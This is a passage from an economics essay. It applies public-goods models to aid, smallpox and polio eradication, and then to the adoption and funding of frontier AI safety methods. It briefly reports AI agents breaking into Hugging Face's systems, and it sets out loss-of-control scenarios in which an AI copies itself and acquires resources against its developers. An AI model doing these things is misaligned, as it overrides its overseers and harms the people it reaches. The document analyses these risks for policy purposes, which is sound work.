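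If the four have to guess who will pay, the mixed equilibrium from the discovery problem applies again, and there is a 32% chance that nobody pays. When the payment is only 1, this chance falls to 7%. The guessing also discourages research. With a payment of 3, a producer in that equilibrium expects the same return whether it pays or waits for someone else to pay, so it can expect only 4 from the adoption stage, which is less than the research cost of 5. A producer will fund the research alone only if it is fairly sure that somebody else will make the payment.

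### Money or help in kind

Economists have mostly studied such payments as foreign aid. Simon Vicary argued in 1990 that donors can give aid for a weakest-link good purely for their own benefit. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, asked when a self-interested rich country would give money to a poor one with which it shares a public good. In their model, the rich country moves first and the poor country responds.

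Whether a rich country gains by giving money to a poor one depends on the aggregation rule. Under the plain sum, if the two countries are equally efficient and both contribute, a gift changes nothing, because the poor country contributes more and the rich one cuts its contribution by the same amount. Under the weakest-link rule, a gift can leave both countries better off. Under best-shot, Jayaraman and Kanbur concluded that the rich country should keep its money and supply the good itself. Xu (2002), in *International best-shot public goods and foreign aid*, corrected this last result by showing that, depending on the countries' preferences, the rich country may do better to contribute nothing and give money to the poor one, which then supplies the good.

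Jayaraman and Kanbur applied both rules to infectious disease. They advised rich countries to develop vaccines themselves, make the results freely available, and then improve poor countries' capacity and willingness to run immunisation programmes. This roughly matches the two-stage good, with aid directed at the second stage, adoption.

To see how aid works under the weakest-link rule, suppose a rich country has an income of 10 and a poor one has 2. Each country's well-being is its private spending multiplied by the level of the public good, so each wants to contribute half its income as long as the other matches it. Without aid, the poor country contributes 1 and the rich one has no reason to contribute more. The table compares this outcome with the results of the gifts that maximize the rich country's well-being.

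| Aid | Level of the good | Rich country's private spending | Poor country's private spending | Rich country's well-being | Poor country's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 in money | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 2.5 in kind | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 12.5 | 5 |

The poor country would put half of any cash aid into private spending. In-kind aid, such as vaccines or medical teams, goes directly into the public good, but the poor country can respond by cutting its own contribution. With an income of 3, it would cut just enough to make the two kinds of aid equivalent. With an income of 2, it would cut its contribution to zero, and each further unit of in-kind aid would add to the public good. A poor country with an income of 4 or more, out of a combined 12, would get no aid of either kind.

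*Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares the two forms of aid and finds that money can leave both countries better off, even when they are equally efficient at producing the good. The case for money is stronger when the recipient can produce the good more cheaply than the donor.

Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested these ideas on 140 students in New Zealand. Each pair had a rich and a poor player, with 10 units of play money between them in each of 30 rounds. In each round they first decided what to give each other and then what to put into the public good. Some pairs could give only money, some could give only help in kind, and others could choose either. In theory, the rich player should have given 1 unit when the incomes were 6.25 and 3.75, and 3 units when they were 8.25 and 1.75, and the level of the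 public good should have been 3 in every case.

| Incomes | Form of aid | Average net aid | Average level of the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | Money | 0.89 | 2.42 |
| 6.25 and 3.75 | In kind | 0.94 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | Money | 2.82 | 2.46 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | In kind | 2.73 | 2.77 |

These averages cover the last 20 rounds. Donors gave nearly as much as theory predicts, but the level of the good still fell short. Lei and colleagues think money worked better at the smaller income gap mainly because players coordinated better, and help in kind worked better at the larger gap because players, especially the poor one, spent less privately. When donors could choose, they preferred to give in kind at both gaps, even though this was not always in their interest.

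Giving aid seems to have left rich players better off at the larger gap but not at the smaller one. In the best equilibrium without aid, the rich player would have earned 25 per round at the smaller gap and 19 at the larger one. With one fixed kind of aid, rich players averaged 22 to 24 at the smaller gap and 24 to 26 at the larger one. This comparison favors the case without aid, since real pairs might not have reached the best equilibrium. The experiment also had only one donor in each pair, so it didn't test whether several donors would have left the giving to each other.

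### Agreements with side payments

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, by Caparrós and Finus, models a case with several donors. Countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then choose the level of the good that is best for them as a group, while each outsider acts for itself. Members can pay each other, and each ends up with what it would have got by leaving, plus a share of whatever remains. An agreement can therefore hold only if its total gains cover the sum of what each member could get by leaving.

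Agreements among unlike countries fail without such payments. With them, even an agreement that includes every country can hold, and differences between countries may help. An example shows which differences help. Suppose supplying a level Q of the good costs each country Q²/2. A reluctant country values each unit at 2, while two keen countries each value it at 6. Without an agreement, each country supplies 2, so the reluctant country nets 2 and each keen one nets 10.

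If one keen country signs an agreement with the reluctant one, the best level for the pair is 4. The reluctant country's net benefit falls from 2 to 0, so its partner has to pay it at least 2. The partner can afford this because its net benefit before the payment rises from 10 to 16. The other keen country also goes up to 4 and nets 16 without paying anybody.

An agreement among all three would raise the level to 4.7 and the total net benefit from 32 to 32.7. But each keen country would demand at least 16, which it could get by leaving, and the reluctant one would demand 2. These demands total at least 34, which is more than 32.7, so the larger agreement fails. The loss is small because one payer achieves nearly as much as all three members could. The two keen countries still have to settle which of them will pay.

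With one keen country and two reluctant ones, an agreement among all three does hold, because nobody else could pay if the keen country left, and the level would fall back to 2. However, the agreement adds only 2.7 to the total, compared with the 10.7 that a full agreement would have added in the first case. Payment is therefore more reliable when there is only one rich beneficiary, while having several makes it more valuable but also gives each of them a reason not to pay.

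### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication is the best-known case of rich countries paying for others to adopt. By 1967 they had eliminated the disease at home, but it still killed 1.5 to 2 million people that year in developing countries. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) estimates that eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, for a total international outlay of about $100 million over roughly ten years. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits were about 450 times the cost.

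The United States could have paid the whole international cost of eradicating smallpox and still gained. It saved about $150 million a year by no longer needing to vaccinate, which is worth about $5 billion at the same discount rate, or 50 times that cost. The model therefore predicts that at least one country would pay. Countries did pay, but Barrett calls the financing "miserly". The United States gave the most, yet the programme met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, contributed. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that the effort very nearly failed.

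Barrett suggests that the United States may have held back because it hoped others would contribute and thought that countries sharing the benefits should share the cost. His other explanation is that, although many people in each rich country gained a little from eradication, no group had a strong reason to lobby for it.

Strategic waiting alone doesn't seem to explain the delay. If several countries had each stood to gain as much as the United States, the average delay in the waiting game described earlier would have been at most eight months, because each year of delay would have cost each of them more than the entire programme. Doubt about success doesn't explain much either. Even with only a 10% chance of success, the expected benefit of eradication to the United States would have been five times the cost. The second explanation, and reluctance to pay for others who could afford to contribute,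 probably mattered more. Governments don't behave like single actors that add up national gains, so a high benefit-cost ratio is weaker evidence that somebody will pay than the model implies.

Smallpox is also an imperfect test of paying reluctant countries, because donors were paying for help that willing countries needed. Barrett estimates that India gained about as much each year as the United States, and that eliminating smallpox cost India only about $17 million more than it was already spending. India had already tried to eliminate the disease but failed because it lacked technical and managerial expertise. Endemic countries bore most of the cost, contributing $200 million while international donors gave $98 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which draws on Barrett's article. The donors still struggled to raise the money.

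### Polio

The campaign against polio began in 1988 and learned from this experience. It raised funds more professionally and had the support of Rotary International, an association of service clubs. Rotary and other private organisations gave money and pressed governments to give more, which addressed the lack of a lobby. Poor countries shared the cost here too, and even the poorest paid between a quarter and a half of the cost of local work.

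The campaign still ran short of money. In early 2003 it had to cancel or postpone some of its work, and it then faced a shortfall of $130 million for 2004 and 2005. *Polio health economics* reports that before 2012 the campaign set short-term budgets based largely on the contributions it expected, and that chronic funding gaps led it to plan over several years from 2013. Its strategy for 2022 to 2026 was estimated to cost at least $4.5 billion. According to *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa*, that estimate assumed the campaign would stop the spread of wild poliovirus within one year, and the cost would rise to $5.1 billion if this took two years.

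The United States again seemed to have enough reason to pay. It expected to save about $230 million a year, worth more than $7 billion at a 3% discount rate. But this saving depends on ending vaccination, and *Global Polio Eradication* argues that countries will need to keep using an inactivated vaccine for a substantial period after eradication, in case the virus escapes from a laboratory or from a person with a chronic infection. If the saving starts 15 years later, it is worth about $5 billion. A donor that doubts it will ever start has much less reason to pay.

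Delays can also discourage donors from paying for similar campaigns. The campaign was meant to take 12 years. *Challenges to global measles eradication* notes that the campaign's missed deadlines and rising costs have made donors reluctant to back measles eradication, although it would probably cost less.

### Holding out for more

The reluctant producer in the five-producer example needs 1 to break even, but it could ask for much more. Once the research is finished, the reluctant producer's adoption is worth 7 to a single payer and 28 to the four keen producers together. If the reluctant producer and a single payer split the gain equally, the payment is 4 instead of 1. The payer has already spent 5 on research, so it loses 2 overall, and a producer that foresees this won't do the research.

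Agreeing on the payment before the research begins makes a large difference. The payer has not yet spent anything and can still walk away, so the two sides have only 1 to divide. An equal split gives a payment of 1.5 and leaves the payer 0.5 ahead.

A payer also can't easily threaten to withhold the money. Jayaraman and Kanbur discuss the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a donor attaches conditions to its aid but cares too much about the recipient to enforce them. They suggest that the problem may be even worse when the donor cares only about itself. Under the weakest-link rule, a donor that cuts off a recipient also loses the public good.

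Payments may also tempt willing producers to pretend to be reluctant. If the payer cannot tell which of the other four producers needs the money, and each claims 1, the payer pays 4 in total and again loses 2 by doing the research. Help in kind is harder to exploit this way if it is of little use to producers that could manage without it.

The disease campaigns suggest that hold-out isn't inevitable, since the recipients covered much of the cost. But India would have gained so much from eliminating smallpox that a threat to refuse would have been hard to believe. Hold-out is more likely from actors with little to gain, which are also the ones that need to be paid.

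### What money can't buy

Some actors can't adopt, and giving them money may not help much. India's problem with smallpox was management. A poor country may even struggle to use the aid it gets. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* recounts criticisms published in 2006, including the complaint that poor countries had to make huge efforts to absorb the campaign's resources, and that this harmed their other health work.

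Sometimes the obstacle to adoption is conflict or distrust rather than cost. In 2018 the polio campaign depended on safe access to children whom vaccinators had not yet reached. *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa* lists conflict and conspiracy theories among the obstacles the campaign still faces. Making a vaccine free won't persuade a parent who believes it is harmful. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggested that smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the World Health Organization (WHO) had neither the means nor the authority to bring about.

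Pressure sometimes works where payment fails. The WHO can't punish states, but its polio team publicly named countries and provinces that fell behind. Naming them costs little and, unlike payment, gives nobody a reason to feign reluctance. But it works only if the laggard cares about its reputation, and moral persuasion by the WHO had largely failed before the 2003 SARS outbreak.

### Paying AI developers to adopt

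Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, could pay one another to adopt a safety method by providing free tools, computing credits or engineering help. Grants for AI safety research fund discovery, so they don't solve the adoption problem unless they also make the resulting method cheaper to use.

Free tools have several advantages over a direct payment. Suppose that a tool cuts the cost of adoption from 3 to 1 for all five producers. The reluctant producer, which values full adoption at 2, would then adopt without a payment. The discoverer would be 4 ahead before paying for the tool, compared with 1 if it made the direct payment, so it should be willing to spend up to 3 on building the tool. The tool also makes adoption less risky. To adopt, a keen producer needs only a 10% chance that all the others will, down from 30%. The sponsor doesn't have to work out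 who is reluctant, and nobody can hold out for a tool that is already public.

Computing credits resemble aid in money because, even if the donor tied them to safety work, a developer could run its safety tests on the donated computers and use its own to train a larger model. Engineering help is more like the medical teams that rich countries sent abroad, and it would be most useful to a developer that wanted to adopt a method but lacked the staff. But the developer would have to let the engineers see its models and code, so it might refuse help from a competitor and accept it from a neutral organisation.

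Conditional payments also require the payer to know whether the recipient has adopted the method. Health workers could check progress against smallpox by searching for remaining cases, but outsiders would probably find it much harder to check how a company trained a model, particularly if the method left no clear trace in the model itself. A payer might then have to reward what it can observe, such as published test results, even if a developer could produce those without using the method thoroughly.

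All three kinds of help work best when the main cost of adoption is engineering or computing. If a method makes a model less useful or delays its release, the payment would also have to cover lost business, and the most likely payers would be the recipient's competitors. An outside funder or a government wouldn't have that conflict of interest, but each could still wait for the other to pay.

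## Does frontier AI safety have this structure?

Researchers have often called AI safety a public good, but few have asked which aggregation rule it follows. GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 review from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, noted that collective action on AI depends partly on whether one actor can achieve the result or several must act together. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, gave an example for each rule:

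- **Best-shot:** breakthroughs in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified.
- **Weakest-link:** basic safety and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, since unsafe development in one place could put everybody at risk.
- **Aggregate:** shared standards for assessing safety, which need broad participation.

They present these as approaches to combine, without linking them in sequence as a two-stage good does. Whether that link exists in AI safety depends on several assumptions that seem true of only some safety measures.

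### Is one discovery enough?

Frontier developers build their models in broadly similar ways, so a technique that works on one model, such as a way to stop people from tricking it into breaking its rules, has a fair chance of working on the others. Blomquist and colleagues accept that patents can hold a technique back for a while, but expect it to influence the whole field eventually because AI researchers have traditionally shared their papers and code.

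However, safety research may be a long series of small advances without a decisive breakthrough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms competing to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as AI capabilities pull ahead of it. Results may also go out of date, since a method that controls today's models may fail on next year's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the engineering fields that feed into AI safety as "protean".

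If research is cumulative, a producer working alone may fund the early steps but not the last. Suppose there are five producers, each with an adoption cost of 3, and the research takes three steps that cost 1.5 each. The steps raise each producer's benefit from full adoption to 5, then 8, then 9. If adoption is certain, a lone producer will pay for the first two steps, for a net gain of 2. It won't pay for the third because that step adds only 1 to its benefit, even though it is worth 5 to the group.

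Developers also have to repeat some of the work for every model. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reprints a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice. The scientists asked developers of advanced AI to submit safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a particular system is unlikely to cause harm, so one developer's safety case proves little about another's model.

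In the two-stage model, this repeated work is part of the adoption cost. If fitting and testing a method costs each producer 2, the adoption cost rises from 3 to 5. With b = 10, a producer will then adopt only if it thinks each of the other four is at least 84% likely to adopt, up from 74%. The most the discovery can be worth to a lone sponsor falls from 7 to 5. Best-shot still seems to describe the basic techniques reasonably well, but it leaves out the fitting and testing, which could decide whether anyone uses them.

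### Who has to adopt?

Many companies use AI models, but far fewer train models that could cause a catastrophe. The Venice statement proposed early-warning capability thresholds, below which a model would need only limited testing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the leading firm's capability adds to the danger. Suppose safety research can keep up with a development speed of 0.5, and two firms start with equal capability. If one develops at a speed of 1, the danger grows by 0.5 a year, and the other firm can't reduce it by slowing down. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link good, but only among firms that could take the lead.

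Counting those firms requires a measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

The top score in Epoch's data was 159, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot each had a model within 8 points of it, and two more Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai, were within 10. Including OpenAI, that makes five developers within 8 points and seven within 10. These are minimum counts, because Epoch scores only models with enough public benchmark results. With b = 10 and c = 3, each producer needs the others to be 74% reliable if there are five producers,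 and 82% reliable if there are seven.

The count also grows over time if the threshold is a fixed level of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, when it was the leading model. By the end of April 2026, at least five other developers had reached that score, and Z.ai was a fraction of a point short. In the earlier example where each producer had a 5% chance of being unwilling, a lone sponsor would pay for the discovery if there were seven producers but not if there were eight. A sponsor might therefore have paid for a method for models at GPT-5's level in 2025 but not a year or two later.

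Newer models have strengthened the case for counting Z.ai and Moonshot. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

The four-month lag is uncertain. Epoch gets six months if an open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. The true gap may be wider still, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026.

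If researchers can find a safety method only by studying a model that already has the dangerous capability, this lag leaves them perhaps four to seven months to find it and persuade others to adopt it before an open model catches up.

### Loss of control

Even if we know who the producers are, one producer's refusal to adopt a safety measure defeats the others' efforts only if its unsafe model cancels the protection that their safe models provide. This is easiest to imagine with loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. If the system could copy itself and acquire resources, one developer's failure could harm everyone, however safe the other developers' models were.

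But safe models might help people detect and contain such a system. This would be more likely to work if the developers that had adopted the method also had the most capable models. In that case, a developer well behind the frontier might do little damage by refusing to adopt it.

Another objection holds even if nobody can contain the system. One failure may be enough to cause a disaster, but each developer adds separately to the chance of disaster, so the total risk is closer to a sum than to a weakest link. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs whose research adds to a shared hazard, and in its calibrated cases the total risk rises with the number of labs.

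Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a safety method cuts this to 0.5%. The total risk is 9.6% if nobody adopts the method and 2.5% if everybody does. If one developer refuses, the total risk is 3.9%, so the other four still achieve about 80% of the possible reduction. Suppose instead that each developer's chance is 90% without the method and 1% with it. One refusal then raises the total risk from 5% to 90%, and the other four achieve only about 10% of the possible reduction.

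So loss of control follows the weakest-link rule if an unprotected model is very likely to cause a disaster, and something like a sum if it is unlikely to. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about which game developers are playing. Suppose full adoption is worth 10 to each developer and adopting costs each one 3. With the lower risks, a developer's own adoption is worth only about 2 to it, whatever the others do, so it refuses, like the owners who wouldn't pay for the lighthouse. With the higher risks, the last developer's adoption is worth 9 to it, and the developers face an assurance game.

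These figures assume that failures are independent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, discusses the concern that systems built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities. If every developer adopts the same method and it has a hidden flaw, their models could all fail together. That would be a reason to pay for a different method even after the first succeeded.

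### Misuse

Someone who wants to misuse AI, for example to attack a computer network, can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. Safeguards on four models may achieve little if a fifth is just as capable and has none.

Open-weight models make this problem much worse. AISI points out that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it, and that the developer can't recall the model. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers usually only had to ask again. The developer's important choice comes before release, because afterwards the safeguards stay in place only if every user chooses to keep them.

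Defenders can use AI too, and they may have access to better models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported signs that AI was finding software vulnerabilities at scale, with a spike in disclosures after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, arrived. If the leading models let defenders fix flaws before attackers get similar capabilities, protection is closer to a better-shot good.

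Defence has already worked in at least one case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. His objection seems strong, because an AI company is much better equipped to defend itself than most of the likely victims are.

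Even a published fix can help attackers for a while. Epoch's researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. So defence also has two steps: one team can find a flaw, but every user has to install the update. Unlike a pure weakest-link good, though, an update protects whoever installs it even if others don't.

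A head start probably helps less against a biological weapon, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The weakest-link rule is therefore more plausible for misuse of biology than for hacking.

Where defence works, it can weaken the incentive to adopt safeguards. Suppose protection from misuse is worth 10 to each producer, and defenders secure 7 of this whatever the producers do. Safeguards on every model would add only 3. If adopting them costs each producer 3, no producer gains by doing so, even if it is certain that all the others will.

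### Product failures and private returns

An ordinary product failure, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, mostly harms the developer's own customers, who can leave or sue. A developer that prevents such failures therefore keeps most of the benefit whether or not its rivals do the same. This resembles the earlier case of a method worth adopting alone.

Private returns could also pay for protection against worse failures. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product, and fixing that problem may teach developers how to control more powerful systems. If commercial and catastrophic failures have the same causes, the market could supply much of the protection everybody needs.

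Customers have little reason to pay extra for a small reduction in a risk that everybody shares. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may provide too little AI safety, because a company pays for safety measures but gets only some of the benefits. Lawsuits correct this only partly, since a company can't pay more than it is worth, even if it causes ten times that much damage.

Safety research faces a similar problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that exploratory safety research is probably underfunded because its costs are fixed and upfront, while others benefit from the results. Competition may make this worse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition could drive developers into a race to the bottom, in which they build models faster than they build safeguards.

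Private returns probably lead developers to adopt some safety measures, but not the most thorough ones. Suppose a basic version of a method costs 1 and prevents visible failures worth 2 to the developer. A thorough version costs 3 and prevents failures worth 2.5, and it also gives each developer another 7.5 if all of them use it. A developer gains 1 from the basic version whatever the others do, so it will use at least that. The thorough version costs 2 more and adds only 0.5 in private benefits, so a developer will choose it only if it sees at least a 20% chance that all the others will too.

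With five developers, each of the others would have to be about 67% reliable, compared with 74% if the whole benefit of 10 depended on full adoption. Private returns therefore reduce the adoption problem but don't remove it. They could also hide it, because an outsider who saw every developer using the basic version might conclude that adoption had succeeded.

### Safety methods that raise capability

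Some safety methods also make models more capable, or need capable models to work. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, which may help people oversee AI systems but may also help them build more sophisticated and riskier applications. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", or describing capability advances as safety work.

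A safety method that also improves capabilities is easier to get adopted, because each developer gains from using it. The difficulty is getting access to the method, since a developer that shares it also helps its rivals compete.

Other methods are easier to share but give developers less reason to use them. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols, monitoring tools, access controls, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans among the measures that developers can separate from capability. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that sharing tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities could leak sensitive information.

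The two-stage model also assumes that full adoption is beneficial, and some philosophers would question that. *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI to a climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up and gets hurt more badly. Likewise, a safety measure does harm if it only postpones an AI failure until systems are more powerful.

This conclusion follows from its assumptions, but they are strong. Suppose a failure today would cost 10, and a safety measure postpones it until it would cost 50. The measure is still worth adopting if it has more than an 80% chance of preventing the failure altogether. If AI brings benefits worth 20 in the meantime, that chance only needs to exceed 40%. The argument is therefore stronger against measures that mainly encourage developers to build more powerful systems than against measures that could prevent failure for good.

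Sharing capabilities might reduce the danger in one respect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every lab immediately published all its capabilities findings, each lab's research would advance every lab, and each would bear all the hazard it added instead of leaving part of it to others. But real releases come late, omit some research and reach foreign rivals, so this is a weak reason to worry less about the spread of capabilities.

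### Which rule fits which measure?

The two-stage good fits best where a technique works on many models and any capable model without it is very likely to cause serious harm. The table shows which rule seems to fit each kind of safety measure and what could change that.

| Safety measure | Rule that fits best | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a basic technique | Best-shot, or better-shot if each team is unlikely to succeed | Different models may need different techniques |
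| Fitting and testing a technique on one model | None, since each developer does its own work | Shared tools could replace some of the work |
| Setting standards for safety tests | Sum | One trusted body might write them alone |
| Slowing the growth of capabilities | Weakest-link among developers that could take the lead | One developer may be too far ahead for others to matter |
| Preventing loss of control | Weakest-link if unprotected models are very likely to cause disaster, otherwise closer to a sum | Safe models may be able to contain an unsafe one |
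| Safeguards against misuse | Weakest-link among models capable enough to do harm | Strong defences make each unprotected model less dangerous |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Better-shot | Attackers may exploit a fix before users install it |
| Making products reliable | None, since most of the benefit is private | One developer's accident may damage trust in all of them |

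## Who funds and shares discoveries in AI safety?

If discovering a basic safety technique is a best-shot good, we would expect the actor with the most to gain relative to its costs to pay for it while the others free-ride. Outside the companies that build frontier models, one funder does provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, but it is a charity with no more to lose from a catastrophe than anyone else.

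### Who pays

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much each main philanthropic funder gives. The table shows these estimates, in millions of dollars, for the funders that have one for both years.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
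| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Three smaller funders | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because some funders give money to other funders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also plans to spend part of its share on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

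Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017.

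The bulletin doesn't cover what developers spend on their own safety research, which could change the picture a good deal. Comparing that with their spending on capability would be difficult even with full accounts, because the same work often serves both purposes. But philanthropy clearly has less money to work with. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an "enormous difference in capital" between nonprofits and frontier developers. Even with its grant, Resolution, which does alignment research, plans no large training runs and won't match the shares that developers offer their staff. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend.)

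Governments fund this research too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total reached £27 million after new partners joined. That total includes money from companies and philanthropies, and is less than a quarter of Resolution's grant. AISI also does its own research, so the UK government spends more on this work than it contributes to the fund.

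### Do the actors with most at stake pay most?

A charity can be the largest funder because it counts benefits to other people. In the two-stage example, the discovery was worth 7 to each of five producers if adoption was certain. If it cost 20, no producer would pay for it alone, but a charity that counted all five producers' benefits in full would value it at 35 and pay. So the concentration of funding fits the best-shot prediction only if we measure an actor's stake by how much it cares about the result.

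By the same reasoning, governments should pay a great deal, since they represent millions of people who would benefit. The Alignment Project looks small by that standard. As with smallpox, it seems a country may contribute little even when it would benefit greatly.

Developers have a commercial stake as well. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment makes AI systems more useful, so companies already have strong reasons to work on it. It warns that public or charitable money may replace what companies would have spent. Suppose a technique costs 5 to discover and is worth 7 to one developer. That developer would pay for it anyway, so a grant of 5 only saves the developer money. If the technique is instead worth 2 to each of five developers and 30 to the public, no developer would pay for it alone, and a grant may be the only way to get it.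 The paper therefore advises funders to favour work that greatly reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it improves the product.

Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which research makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everybody else. Suppose release earns the developer 10, and an accident would cost the developer 20 and everybody else 80. With a 60% chance of an accident, the developer expects to lose 2 and holds the system back. If a new technique cuts the chance to 30%, the developer expects to gain 4 and releases it, while everybody else expects to lose 24. Counting everybody's gains and losses, release is worthwhile only if the chance is below 10%. A safety discovery can therefore do harm if the rules still allow such a release, which is why Guest and colleagues suggest licensing.

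### Duplication and waiting

The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so competitors are paying into one fund. This resembles the pooling that actors need when a discovery costs more than it is worth to any one of them. But OpenAI could probably have paid for the whole fund. It contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), while the OpenAI Foundation promises at least $1 billion over a year across all its programmes in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

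Variety seems to explain OpenAI's funding of outside research better than cost does. OpenAI wrote that outside research matters most if today's dominant methods stop working, and it wanted that research to be "uncorrelated". According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it also said outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. This matches the earlier result that a second team adds little if it tries the same approach as the first. The 60 projects look varied. A group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, while two Stanford researchers are trying to make training results more predictable.

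Duplication between developers is harder to judge, because they don't have to reveal their research plans. Waiting should be easier to detect. Other philanthropists don't seem to be holding back in the hope that Coefficient Giving will pay. If they were, its growth should have led them to give less, but the other funders in the table expect to increase their giving from about $140 million to $780 million. Coefficient Giving isn't obviously waiting for them either. It took only six weeks to confirm Resolution's grant, even though Resolution expects a large inflow of money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public.

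This is fairly good evidence against strong free-riding among philanthropists in 2026. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, when they may have waited until the danger seemed closer. Alarming progress in AI or rising technology share prices could also have led all of them to give more at once, which would have hidden some free-riding.

### What low spending can't show

Even if we knew exactly how much each developer spent, we couldn't tell from a low figure whether the developer was free-riding or doubted that its competitors would use the result.

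A shortage of researchers could also keep spending low. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) says that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Resolution's grant is consistent with this, since $52 million of its $160 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications and funded 60. That could reflect a shortage of money rather than of researchers, but reviewers also screened for relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team, so we can't tell how many good projects went without funding.

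What developers do with methods that are already free is a better guide to whether more research money would help.

### What developers share and withhold

Developers give away some safety tools. Anthropic has been especially active in releasing systems in which AI agents do safety research. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*) released the code for an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wen and colleagues also published the code for their system, and Anthropic has since released a third.

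These tools are useful to competitors but don't reveal how to build a frontier model. Developers have a commercial reason to keep their most capable models private, which limits what outsiders can do with a published method. For example, outsiders can read how Anthropic tested a technique on an unreleased model, but they have to repeat the test on a different one.

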